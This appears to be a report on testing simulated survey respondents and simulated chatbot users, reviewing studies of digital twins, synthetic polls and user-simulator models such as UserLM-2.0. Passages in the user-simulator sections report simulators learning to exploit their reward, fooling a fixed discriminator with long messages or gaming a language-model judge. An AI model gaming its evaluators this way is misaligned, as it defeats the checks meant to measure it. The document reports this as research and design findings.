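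| Simile: 85% normalized accuracy | Survey answers from 1,052 people | Partly; 27 questions overlapped with the interview | Prompts with only demographics or a short self-description | Researchers who later founded Simile, with colleagues | Partly; access to individual answers is restricted |
| Gallup: close enough to continue | Answers from Gallup's panel | Not stated | None reported | Gallup, Simile's partner | No |
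| Artificial Societies: 86% overlap | 1,000 survey questions or 1,000 surveys | Not stated in its summary | Invented characters, 67% | Artificial Societies | Not without access to the product |
| Aaru: closer to behaviour than a survey | EY's investor survey, with records of behaviour for two topics | Clients can withhold the answers in blind reruns | The survey itself | Aaru, with EY's survey | Not without access to the product and EY's data |
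| StatSocial: average error of 3.3 points | Published polls | Doubtful, because the results were public | Typical error of probability panels, 1 to 3 points | StatSocial | Only with access to the twins; the polls are public |

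## Testing simulated respondents independently

Vendors, their partners or their founders ran most of the tests that vendors cite, so a buyer also needs tests by people who gain nothing if the simulation does well. Some of the most active outside testers sell surveys of real people, so they may benefit if the simulation does badly. The best protection against both kinds of bias is a design that leaves the tester few choices to make after seeing the results.

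### What makes a test fair

A fair test has to use new questions, because a language model may have been trained on the results of any published survey or experiment and could repeat them instead of predicting them. Peng and colleagues, whose study of digital twins comes closest to a fair test, saw this happen when they tested people's tendency to stick with a default option. The twins reproduced the tendency strongly in a classic published experiment but not at all in an unpublished one.

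The tester then puts the new questions to real people and to simulations of those same people, and compares the answers person by person, because comparing only the totals would hide errors that cancel out. A test with 100 people is too small to distinguish a slightly useful simulation from a useless one, since the 95% margin of error around a correlation of 0.2 is about plus or minus 0.2. With 700 people, the margin is about 0.07.

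The same language model should also answer the questions with no information about the person, and again with only demographics. Without these comparisons, nobody can tell whether the expensive personal data made a difference. If the client cares about particular groups, the tester has to choose them beforehand and recruit enough real people from each. In a group of 100, the margin of error on a figure of 50% is about ten points, so a six-point gap between the simulation and real people could be sampling error.

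The tester should preregister the study by publishing the questions and the planned analysis before collecting any answers. A tester who tries six models and three measures can usually find one combination that makes the simulation look good and another that makes it look bad. For a commercial product, the vendor should run its system while the tester withholds the human answers. Then the vendor can't blame a bad result on the tester's poor imitation of that system.

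### Columbia's test of digital twins

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, started from the public dataset Twin-2K-500. It covers more than 2,000 Americans, each of whom had spent nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and 1,784 took part, with an average of about 700 per study. The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and asked it the same new questions.

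The studies had 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers preregistered the studies, the outcomes and the use of correlation. They chose the accuracy measure and the baselines later, so comparisons using them are exploratory. *Science Advances* published the final version in September 2026. The paper had first circulated under another title, as a "mega-study" of digital twins.

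The table shows the main results. The accuracy measure gives credit for near misses, and the correlation shows how well the simulation distinguishes people who give high answers from people who give low ones.

| What the simulation used | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
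| The same model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The same model with all the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers in addition to the 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could easily be chance. In an earlier study of the same panel, people matched their own previous answers with an accuracy of 0.817, but on different tasks, so that figure is only a rough ceiling for this test. The twins close 63% of the gap between random answers and that ceiling, while the model given no information about the person closes 56%.

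The correlations are more favourable to the twins. Their answers correlated positively with people's on 157 of the 164 outcomes, and the average was about a third higher than with demographics alone. A company could get some help from such twins in deciding which customers to approach first, though they would still get many of them in the wrong order. (The model with no personal information scored above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

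One reason the correlations are low is that the earlier answers contain limited information about the new questions. In a preliminary version of the paper, Peng and colleagues gave the same information to a conventional statistical model and trained it on other participants' answers to each new question. Even after training on 650 people's answers, the model's correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had no such answers, ranked people about as well as the model did when trained on roughly 180 people, and were about as accurate as the model when trained on 75. So the twins save a company some interviews, but far fewer than a vendor offering thousands of respondents might suggest.

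Other models and settings made little difference. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the panel's data. The best result came from GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning and with its random variation set to zero, which raised the correlation to 0.232. A summary one tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well, so a builder could save most of the cost of processing them. Newer models may do better, but Park and colleagues gained only four points by moving from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5, which suggests the improvement would be modest.

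### Whom and what the twins got wrong

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.13 from the answer the model gave when given only the person's demographics, and by 0.25 from the person's real answer.

The twins were most accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The result for moderates may be partly due to the lack of variation in the twins' answers, since a simulation that avoids extreme answers will be closer to people who also avoid them. For a company whose customers are poorer or less educated than average, the twins will probably be less accurate than they were overall.

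Some of the errors would matter to a product team. The twins expressed more acceptance of hiring algorithms than people did, rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, and reported less use of Netflix and TikTok. In a study about fees and surcharges, they tended to answer factual questions perfectly, while real people made mistakes. A company that used such twins to test whether customers understood its charges would probably overestimate their understanding.

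The twins also failed to reproduce two effects that matter for pricing. Adding a clearly inferior option can make a similar but better one more popular, and people often prefer the middle of three options. The twins would therefore be a poor guide to how customers respond to a menu of subscription plans.

Correlations were higher for questions about personality, reasoning and people's dealings with technology. They were lower for questions about politics, questions with a socially desirable answer, questions that asked people to judge something as good or bad, and questions that were shown to participants in different versions. Product research often asks people for judgements and compares versions, so this pattern is discouraging for companies.

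An expert's guess might sometimes be a better guide than the twins. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The real effect for people fell within the 95% confidence interval of the predictions in all five experiments, while the effect for twins fell outside it in three. Experts struggled to foresee how twins would behave, so a manager's confidence in a simulation can't replace a test of it. Their success with people suggests that asking the client's own staff to predict the result first could be another cheap baseline.

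### Building a simulated poll from census records

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations fail. It also has the human answers needed to test them, and it publishes its prompts and question wording. It has tested only simulations it built itself, not those of rival companies.

In the most elaborate attempt, from June 2026, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulated poll they could. Verasight calls the simulated people digital twins, but none of them represents an identifiable person. The test could therefore compare figures for the whole population and for groups within it, but not individual people's answers. It worked as follows:

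1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from anonymous census records, each with a real combination of age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. Add facts about the local area, such as its median income and how it voted in 2020.
3. Predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news, using statistical models of about 15,000 people whom Verasight had surveyed.
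4. Give each profile to GPT-5.4, tell it to reason about the person's likely views, and ask for a probability for every possible answer to 16 political questions.
5. Weight the simulated people to match the census and the earlier surveys, then add up the probabilities.

In one version, the researchers also asked the model to estimate the national result directly, and moved the simulated total halfway towards that estimate.

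Asking for probabilities keeps the less popular answers from disappearing. The average error was 6.6 percentage points. On presidential approval and voting for Congress, the error was about two points, not much worse than the error of about one point that a new random sample of 1,000 people would typically have. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about an American military strike in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training had ended. The error was 10.1 points on whether people would consider voting for a new party.

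The simulation did well on questions where party loyalty largely determines the answer. Morris and colleagues say that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in presidential approval and voting for Congress. But pollsters ask both questions constantly, so a client can look up the answers for free.

Errors within each party were much larger, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. A real poll of 1,000 people might include 300 Democrats, and its figures for them would be off by about two points because of random error. The simulated Democrats and Republicans were too similar to each other, and the errors partly cancelled out in the total.

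Other simulations have exaggerated the differences between groups. In Verasight's first test, reported in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), 85% of simulated Black respondents disapproved of Donald Trump, compared with 70% of real ones. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers nearly universal. A client therefore can't correct a simulation by assuming that it always exaggerates or always understates group differences.

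Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. Telling the model to reason about each person before answering helped more, reducing the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse, because the simulated people all moved towards the national opinion described in the news.

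Some design choices favoured the simulation, despite Verasight's interest in seeing it fail. The researchers compared several versions on the same 16 questions, so the final error may be lower than it would be on a fresh set. They also told the model in the prompt how often to expect "don't know", with a range of 18% to 35% for obscure policies. The human figures came from the same pool of 15,000 people who had supplied the data for the third step. Comparing the simulation with a conventional statistical model of those people's answers would show how much the language model adds.

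### Health care, coffee and other everyday subjects

Political polls are probably among the easiest surveys to simulate, because models are trained on so much text about them. In January 2026, Verasight reported a broader test using 52 single-answer questions submitted by outside researchers. The average error was 14.5 points overall, and ranged by topic from 12.1 for politics to 23.4 for health care. The simulation came within four points on whether people would like to visit a "Trump Land" theme park, but missed by about 30 points on whether they had received inadequate medical care. Party loyalty is a much better predictor of the first answer than of the second.

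An error of 14.5 points is especially large for questions that had about six options on average. If people split 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% between six options, assuming that every option is equally popular would miss by an average of 10.6 points. So a method that used no information might have beaten this simulation, and Verasight could check that with the data it already has.

The simulated respondents did so badly on questions that allow several answers that Verasight left those questions out of the average. They never chose 24 of the 77 available options, including one that 40% of people selected. Such questions are common in market research, for instance when a company asks which features customers use.

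The prompt may have made these results worse. In Verasight's published example, the prompt told the model to predict reactions to "a political survey", although the question was about which animals people could beat in a fight. It also asked for one answer per persona instead of probabilities. A vendor could fairly object that a better method would have given more accurate results, though the size of the improvement would depend on the subject.

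Verasight's test of market research has the same limitation. Morris and Leff (2025), in *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, asked 1,519 Americans about coffee and simulated their answers with GPT-5. The average error was 19.8 points. In the survey, 56% of people drank coffee at least once a day, compared with 91% of the simulated respondents. While 17% of people said they never drank coffee, none of the simulated respondents said so. Asked to choose among six new autumn drinks, 66% of the simulated respondents picked the same one. People were more evenly divided, with four drinks each getting between 18% and 21%.

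Verasight got its most encouraging result for digital twins in a second experiment with the same people, when it added each person's coffee habits to the prompt, such as how often they drank lattes and how much they spent. The error fell from 20 points to 9 on a question about Starbucks prices, and from 18 to 11 on the new drinks. But the simulation produced no customers who thought Starbucks charged about the same as other chains.

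Verasight wrote in its June 2026 report that more data "didn't help", but its summary of earlier work leaves out the coffee study. The claim fits the company's political tests better. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) added people's voting records and their opinion of tariffs to the prompts. The version with the most information came within one point on voting for Congress, but it was the least accurate on presidential approval and missed by 11.3 points on immigration. Opinions on tariffs may not help much in predicting views on immigration, whereas coffee habits are closely related to which coffee someone would buy.

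On new questions, simulated respondents can reverse a finding as well as make it less precise. In the first report, Morris asked whether the government should limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. Of the real respondents, 28% said yes, 43% preferred to keep the rules and 29% didn't know. The simulation showed 59% in favor, 41% opposed and nobody undecided, which would have led a politician who relied on it to back the less popular side.

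BCG, a consultancy that recommends simulated panels, says that traditional research will remain the main method for assessing "a radically new product idea". It considers pricing suitable for simulation, but one test against a real pricing project was discouraging. *Can Generative AI Replace Market Research?*, published by AAPOR, an American association of survey researchers, describes an attempt to reproduce a 2023 project for a premium brand sold in warehouse clubs. It concludes that a language model could not replace the research if no data were collected. The model tested had no data to work from, so the result is weak evidence about panels built from a client's own sales records.

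A vendor that offers repeated runs as evidence of quality has shown only that its product gives stable results, which may still be wrong. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research centre's summary of a study by Jahn and colleagues, describes 21 simulated versions of a survey about plant-based meat alternatives. The researchers made them with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and compared them with three samples of real people. The simulations became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's. Three of the four researchers work at universities and one works at experial Research Lab.

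### Interviews and usability tests

There is much less evidence about simulated interviews, although vendors sell them widely. Lewis and Sauro looked for peer-reviewed experiments relevant to research on product users and found 12. Only one involved interviews, and the other 11 covered psychology experiments, surveys and social research. None directly tested quantitative user research, such as timing people as they complete tasks on a website.

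Across the 12 papers, Lewis and Sauro counted nine encouraging findings and 14 discouraging ones. One paper could contribute several findings, and most of the models are now old, so the details are more useful than the count. Simulated and human results often rose and fell together (four encouraging findings on correlation, one discouraging). All three findings on whether simulated answers varied as much as people's were discouraging. In one paper, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of 14 classic studies and failed to reproduce five. The researchers couldn't analyse the other six because the model's answers varied too little.

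In the interview experiment, 19 researchers repeated their own recent projects with a language model. The comparison was natural because each researcher already knew what real participants had said. But that knowledge may also have led them to steer the conversation towards their earlier findings, which could help to explain why the simulated stories seemed so familiar at first. The main evidence was the researchers' own judgement. The model they used, GPT-4 Turbo, is far behind those on sale in late 2026.

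Lewis and Sauro also cite a 2026 preprint by Kuric and colleagues that reviews 182 papers. Lewis and Sauro say the preprint casts strong doubt on whether simulated participants can do more than mimic data researchers have already collected. This is a serious objection to simulated interviews, because companies usually hold interviews to learn something they didn't know to ask about.

A better test of simulated interviews would count how many of their themes match those from real interviews. Suppose a company interviews 30 customers about a delivery app, and two analysts find 20 distinct complaints. A different researcher, who hasn't seen those complaints, interviews 30 simulated customers and finds 25, of which 14 match. The simulation has found 70% of the real complaints (14 / 20), and 44% of its own have no match (11 / 25). Some of the 11 may be real problems that the customer interviews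 missed, so the company should check them before calling them false.

Neither percentage means much without a comparison. A second set of 30 real interviews would not find exactly the same 20 complaints, so its overlap with the first set is the most that can be expected of the simulation. For a baseline, the researcher can ask the language model to list likely complaints about delivery apps without simulating anyone. If that list also contains 14 of the 20, the simulated interviews have added only descriptive detail.

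Usability tests allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can watch where people get stuck. If a simulated user calls a checkout page confusing, that doesn't show that anyone would abandon a purchase there. The tester should give people and simulated users the same tasks on the same working product, and record which steps each participant fails and how long each participant takes. The product should be unreleased, since a model may have been trained on reviews and support pages that describe the faults of an existing one.

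### What vendors can say in reply

Vendors can answer that these tests used poor data. YouGov (2026), a polling company with its own digital twins, says the difference lies in a "rich, continuously updated and verifiable understanding of real people". The coffee experiment and the gains that Park and colleagues got from interviews and survey answers support the general point. But the Columbia twins also had rich data, and their accuracy hardly improved. The most likely explanation is that the data have to be closely related to the question. A retailer's purchase records may predict a customer's next purchase well without helping to predict their reaction to a new privacy policy. A vendor can show that its data help by running the same questions with and without them.

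Another reply is that a company's own model may be better than the general-purpose models outsiders use. Neither Columbia nor Verasight tested a commercial product, and Lewis and Sauro had seen no peer-reviewed work using Qualtrics's or Aaru's platforms. Peng and colleagues tried Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, and it performed worse than GPT. Their own fine-tuned model didn't beat the ordinary model either. These results make it less likely that special training solves the problem, but they don't rule out a good proprietary model.

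Vendors could answer this themselves by running their own systems on the data Columbia has published for building the twins, comparing the results with the published human answers, and reporting the same measures. This would be only a first check, because the answers are now public and the model could have been trained on them or its developers could have seen them. A stronger test would ask the same people new questions, but only the Columbia team can do that because it keeps the participants' identities private.

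Surveys of people do contain errors, as vendors also point out, but random error is too small to explain the results. Even if people's answers on two occasions had a correlation of only 0.5, a simulation that perfectly predicted each person's underlying opinion would have a correlation of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with their answers on one occasion. The Columbia twins averaged 0.20. Errors in a coffee survey also can't explain why every simulated American drank coffee.

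The objection is stronger when the client wants to predict behaviour, because people's own answers may be a poor guide to what they will do. Columbia and Verasight compared simulations with people's answers, not with records of what those people later did, so their tests don't show whether Aaru or anyone else can predict behaviour better than a survey.

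## Building a simulated chatbot user

Unlike a simulated respondent, a simulated chatbot user has to start a conversation, keep it going and decide when to leave. Its builder therefore has to give it a goal, some knowledge that the assistant lacks, a way of speaking and a rule for when to stop.

Suppose a shop wants to test its customer-service chatbot on a simulated customer whose kettle has broken. The simulated customer's goal is a refund. Its knowledge includes the month of purchase and the account's email address, which the chatbot will have to ask for. It could write curtly and make typing errors. Its stopping rule could be to end the conversation once the chatbot confirms the refund, or after three unhelpful replies.

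A general-purpose language model playing this customer might open with a greeting, give the order number, the date and the fault in three complete sentences, and politely ask for a refund. If the chatbot offers a replacement, the model thanks it, says it would prefer the money, and later says how much it appreciates the help.

A hurried person might just type "kettle lid broke". Asked for the order number, she replies "dont have it, got it in may". The chatbot finds the order through her email address and offers a replacement, and she types "no refund". She means "no, I want a refund", but a chatbot could easily conclude that she doesn't want one. If it understands her, she closes the window without replying. Unlike the polite conversation, which tests little more than whether the chatbot can issue a refund, this one also tests whether it can handle missing details and an ambiguous reply.

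Real simulators can have more parts. AutoSim (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026), built for testing search assistants, also records the conversation and the simulated user's satisfaction, frustration and patience. Simple programs handle its routine decisions, such as when to stop, and a language model writes the messages.

The amount of detail in the goal matters too. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that a simulator with no goal was impossible to steer, while one given every detail just repeated the details. The paper settled on a short summary of what the user wants. A customer-service test still needs the details, since the chatbot will ask for them, but the builder can list them separately and tell the simulator to reveal them only when asked.

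### Why a good assistant makes an odd user

Post-training teaches a model to be clear, patient and helpful, and prompting it to act as a customer doesn't undo this. Naous and colleagues measured how often simulated users revert to acting like assistants. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A person who had asked because she didn't know the answer couldn't give one, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in 61% of 2,000 conversations.

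In another test, the assistant suggested changing the subject, and GPT-4o failed to stick to its original question 29% of the time. It was also very bad at ending conversations, scoring 1 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the share of real endings a simulator finds with the share of its own endings that are right. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on all three tests.

Newer models have similar habits. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with people using a chatbot for coding or writing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the real users on coding, but it rarely produced the terse, businesslike messages that people send, and it added thanks, greetings and farewells that they leave out.

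### What better prompts couldn't fix

A builder's natural response is to write a better prompt. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested how far this can go, using conversations from iKAT, a public test collection for search assistants. With its default prompt, their simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for the real ones. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts messages into simulated and real, and measured its success by its AUC (area under the curve):

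AUC = the probability that a random simulated message gets a higher "simulated" score than a random real one

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 means the classifier separates real and simulated messages perfectly. The default prompt gave an AUC of 0.88, so given one real and one simulated message, the classifier would pick out the simulated one about 88% of the time.

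The researchers tried asking for about 12 words without pleasantries, showing the model real messages to imitate, and having software repeatedly rewrite the prompt and keep the improvements. These methods easily fixed the length, but none brought the AUC much below 0.85. Automatic rewriting cut the average message to 11 words, but 39% of the messages were polite in tone, compared with 21% under the default prompt and 12% of real messages. With real examples in the prompt, messages averaged 12.3 words, but a second classifier distinguished them from real ones as easily as it did messages from the default prompt.

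Changing the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on real iKAT messages, and the AUC fell to 0.45. They then ran four rounds in which the model generated several versions of each message and was trained on the ones the classifier rated most human-looking. The AUC stayed between 0.42 and 0.50, so the ordinary fine-tuning seems to have produced nearly all of the improvement.

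Three people also tried to pick the real user from pairs of conversations. Each was right at least 28 times out of 30 against the default simulator, but only 4 to 11 times against the fine-tuned one. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that people couldn't tell the fine-tuned simulator from a real user, but guessing would give about 15 correct answers, and a score of 4 is too low to be chance. At least one judge could apparently see a difference and consistently took the simulated user for the real one.

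### The bias that realistic messages removed

The unrealistic messages made the search engine look better than it was. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran the simulators' and real users' queries through the same search engine and scored the top five results from 0 to 1, according to how many relevant passages they contained and how high these ranked. On 116 difficult turns from the 2024 collection, real queries scored 0.02 on average, while the default simulator's queries scored 0.15. A company that required a score of 0.05 to launch would have approved the search engine based on the simulated queries, even though it scored below that threshold on real ones.

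On 86% of those turns, the real query found nothing relevant. The default simulator's query found something on 57% of these failed turns, and the fine-tuned simulator's on 14%. The default simulator spelled out what people had left unsaid, which hid failures that a test should reveal. The fine-tuned simulator's overall score was 0.014 too high, which could be chance. Shorter messages alone didn't solve the problem, since a simulator with a terse prompt still scored 0.087 too high.

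The bias depended on the difficulty of the search. On 41 easier turns from 2023, none of the simulators had a detectable bias. The "real" queries came from the organizers of the test collection, not from customers, so a company should repeat the comparison with its own search logs before relying on the figures.

### UserLM: learning from the human side

Naous and colleagues trained a model called UserLM on the user's half of conversations, rather than the assistant's half as developers normally do. They used about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what each user wanted. UserLM then learned to predict each user message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker where the user had stopped. A conversation with four user messages supplied five training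 examples.

One way to measure the result is perplexity, which shows how surprised a model is by what people wrote:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(next token))

A perplexity of 7 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between seven equally likely tokens. On conversations from a different collection, UserLM's perplexity was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an assistant built from the same underlying model, Llama 3. UserLM also scored 64 on the test of ending conversations and tried to answer its own multiple-choice question only 6% of the time. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave UserLM's opening messages an average 80% chance of being human, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

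The researchers then had GPT-4o act as the assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% with UserLM. They interpret the lower score as more realistic. It may be, but UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as forbidding certain programming functions. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the assistant's failures. Testing which score is more realistic would require people to do the same tasks with the assistant.

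### UserLM-2.0 and its changing detector

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, set out to fix UserLM's habit of wandering off or leaving before it had said what it wanted. They kept the training on human messages as a first stage and added reinforcement learning. UserLM-2.0, which they released in October 2026, came out of the following process:

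1. Fine-tune a Llama 3.1 model on the human side of about 168,000 WildChat conversations.
2. Give the model a vague goal and let it hold eight separate conversations with an assistant, each with up to six user messages.
3. Score each conversation for staying on task and sounding natural.
4. Adjust the model so that the kinds of conversation that scored best become more likely.
5. After every 25 rounds of adjustment, retrain the program that scores naturalness, then continue.

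That program, the discriminator, is a classifier like the one in the AutoSim study. It reads the user's messages and estimates the probability that a person wrote them. The whole score is:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies out its goal, repeats an earlier message or starts writing the assistant's lines, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's sub-goals that the messages convey. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator rates the chance of a human author above 50%, and 0 if not. Termination is 0.2 if the simulator leaves after conveying every sub-goal, −0.2 if it leaves too early, and 0 if it never leaves. A conversation that conveys four of five sub-goals, is rated as probably human-written and ends too early would score 1 × (0.8 + 1 − 0.2) = 1.6, or 0 if the simulator had copied out its goal.

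The simulator never sees the list of sub-goals, only a vaguer summary, so it can't earn full coverage by rewording its instructions.

The retraining in the fifth step was essential. When Gul and colleagues kept the first discriminator throughout, the simulator learned within 75 rounds to fool it with fewer, much longer messages. Only 11% of the resulting conversations passed the final test of naturalness, compared with 42% when the researchers left naturalness out of the reward. Retraining the discriminator on examples of the latest trick stops it from rewarding that trick. Half of the new training examples come from earlier rounds, so that old tricks don't start working again.

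The table shows results on 2,000 goals. A conversation passes the naturalness test if at least one of three detectors gives it a score of 50% or more for being human: Pangram, a detector trained on many simulators, or one trained specifically on the simulator being tested. The last of these is the hardest to pass, and the fourth column shows its average estimate of the chance that the user was real. A usable conversation passes the naturalness and quality tests, conveys at least 80% of the sub-goals and ends properly.

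| Who plays the user | Sub-goals conveyed | Passes naturalness test | Specialist detector's estimate | Usable conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt | 79.7% | 10.2% | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| UserLM | 64.2% | 50.2% | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 after the first stage | 76.0% | 68.2% | 25.3% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 96.4% | 80.2% |

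UserLM-2.0 produced more than three times as many usable conversations as the best earlier simulator, for which 14.1% of conversations were usable. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 usable conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205 with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of whose conversations fail the test.

Reinforcement learning improved UserLM-2.0 mainly by keeping it on task. Both the specialist detector and the detector trained on many simulators detected the final model more easily than the first-stage model. Only Pangram rated the final model more human. The extra training therefore seems to have given UserLM-2.0 a recognizable style, even though the discriminator kept changing.

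UserLM-2.0 repeats itself about as often as people do and reveals less in its first message than prompted models, which typically disclose 70% to 77% of their sub-goals there, while people disclose 56%. But it uses a median of 59 words to convey each sub-goal, compared with 34 for people, so it is still wordy for simulating customers who send messages as short as "kettle lid broke".

### Sounding natural and staying on task

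Gul and colleagues also trained versions without parts of the reward. Without the rewards for coverage and termination, 81% of conversations passed the naturalness test, but only 19% were usable, mostly because the simulator often failed to end them. Without the reward for naturalness, the simulator conveyed 90% of the sub-goals, but only 21% of conversations were usable. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* likewise describes simulators trained on chat logs as realistic but hard to control.

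Errors by the simulated customer can make a chatbot score too low or too high. If she never mentions that she wants a refund, the chatbot fails because of the simulator's error, but if she states everything perfectly, the chatbot passes too easily. A tester should therefore read a sample of failed conversations and count how many of the failures the simulator caused.

Discarding the unusable conversations helps, but it removes more of the complex ones. With UserLM-2.0, 91% of conversations with one sub-goal were usable, compared with 13% of those with seven. A company that started with equal numbers of both and kept only the usable ones would have seven times as many simple conversations as complex ones, which it can correct by generating more complex ones. For real users, the usable share fell only from 88% to 82%, so the simulator's much larger drop reflects its own weakness more than a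 harder test.

Both versions of UserLM were trained on people's chats with ChatGPT, and those people may write differently from a shop's customers. Gul and colleagues trained and tested UserLM-2.0 with only one assistant, so its reactions to a much better or worse assistant are uncertain.

### The privacy cost of real conversations

A company can get a closer match by training on its own customers' messages, but the simulator may then repeat them. In the AutoSim study, 1.2% of the fine-tuned model's messages were copies of training messages. The copies were harmless because the training messages were search queries written for a public test. A simulator trained on support logs would, at the same rate, reproduce real customer messages, some of which might contain an address or an account number.

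Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with much more sensitive data in *DIAL*. They trained simulators on up to 160,000 sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the team work. Users had opted in to research with their data, software removed names, phone numbers and email addresses, and the team didn't release the transcripts. These precautions are sensible, but an account of a divorce or an illness can identify a person without a name. Before training, a company should check that its customers' consent covers this use. Afterwards, it should search the simulator's output for long passages that also appear in the logs.

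Gul and colleagues suggest training on artificial conversations that remain natural, or using training methods designed to protect privacy. Neither they nor Zhu and colleagues tested such a method. A prompted model avoids the problem because it needs no customer logs, but its simulated customers are again clear and patient.

### Measuring likeness without rewarding imitation

The simplest way to score a simulated message is to compare it with what the real person wrote next. But the same person could have written many other things, and a simulator that found a different, equally plausible reply would get a low score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead had a large language model look at a person's earlier messages and two possible replies, one real and one simulated, and rate from 1 to 7 which was more likely to be the real one. A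 rating of 7 meant that the simulated reply seemed much more human. They used the rating as a reward:

reward = (the rating, or 5 if it is higher, − 1) ÷ 6

The cap at 5 is there because a simulator that seems more human than people has probably learned to exploit the judge, as happened in the team's early experiments. In a test with 360 people, judges mistook the simulated chat message for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a simulator trained to match the content of real replies. On Reddit discussions, the two methods did about equally well.

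This seems to contradict Gul and colleagues, whose simulators became less natural when a language model judged them. But their judge was much smaller and picked the real conversation only 71% of the time in a check. Wang and colleagues also penalized messages that were much longer or shorter than the real reply, whereas messages in Gul and colleagues' study grew to up to 400 words. A language model can probably work as a judge, but only if people check the results.

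Mehri and colleagues measure behaviour instead of wording. A language model describes how the user behaves in each conversation, including how they make requests, respond to answers, provide background and express themselves. Software then sorts the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour and compares how often real and simulated users fall into each group. One of their measures picks up behaviour that the simulator misses:

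missed behaviour = the sum over all groups of (real share × log(real share ÷ simulated share))

If 20% of real users but only 5% of simulated ones give terse orders, that group adds 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.28. Swapping the real and simulated shares measures behaviour that the simulator invents.

On a measure that combines the two, the difference between two sets of real users was 0.03 for coding, and the difference between real users and the best simulator was 0.25. When the researchers compared the text of the conversations directly, every simulator looked close to real users, largely because both used similar words about the same subjects. A comparison of raw text can therefore make a poor simulator look good.

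A simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to match the stance and emotion behind a person's reply as well as its content. In the behavioural comparison, it practically tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for first place on coding, but in the test by Gul and colleagues, only 1.4% of its conversations passed as natural. Gul and colleagues had to leave most of the simulator's persona fields blank, which may have lowered its score. Even so, detectors of AI text and comparisons of behaviour clearly measure different things.

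Neither kind of likeness guarantees a useful test. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) studied simulators that click on search results and found almost no relationship between how well they fooled a classifier and how well they ranked search engines (a correlation of 0.09 over 48 comparisons). In one collection, a classifier detected two simulators about equally easily, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.92. One ranked the search engines almost correctly, but the other did hardly better than chance because it clicked on results near the top whether or not they were relevant. A simulated chatbot user that writes like a customer but accepts any answer could mislead a tester in the same way.

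A classifier can also succeed for reasons unrelated to behaviour, such as a missing time stamp in the simulated data. Zerhoudi recommends training it again on such technical information alone, and once more with the labels "real" and "simulated" shuffled. Both AUCs should be close to 0.5. If they aren't, the original result is weak evidence of how the simulator behaves.

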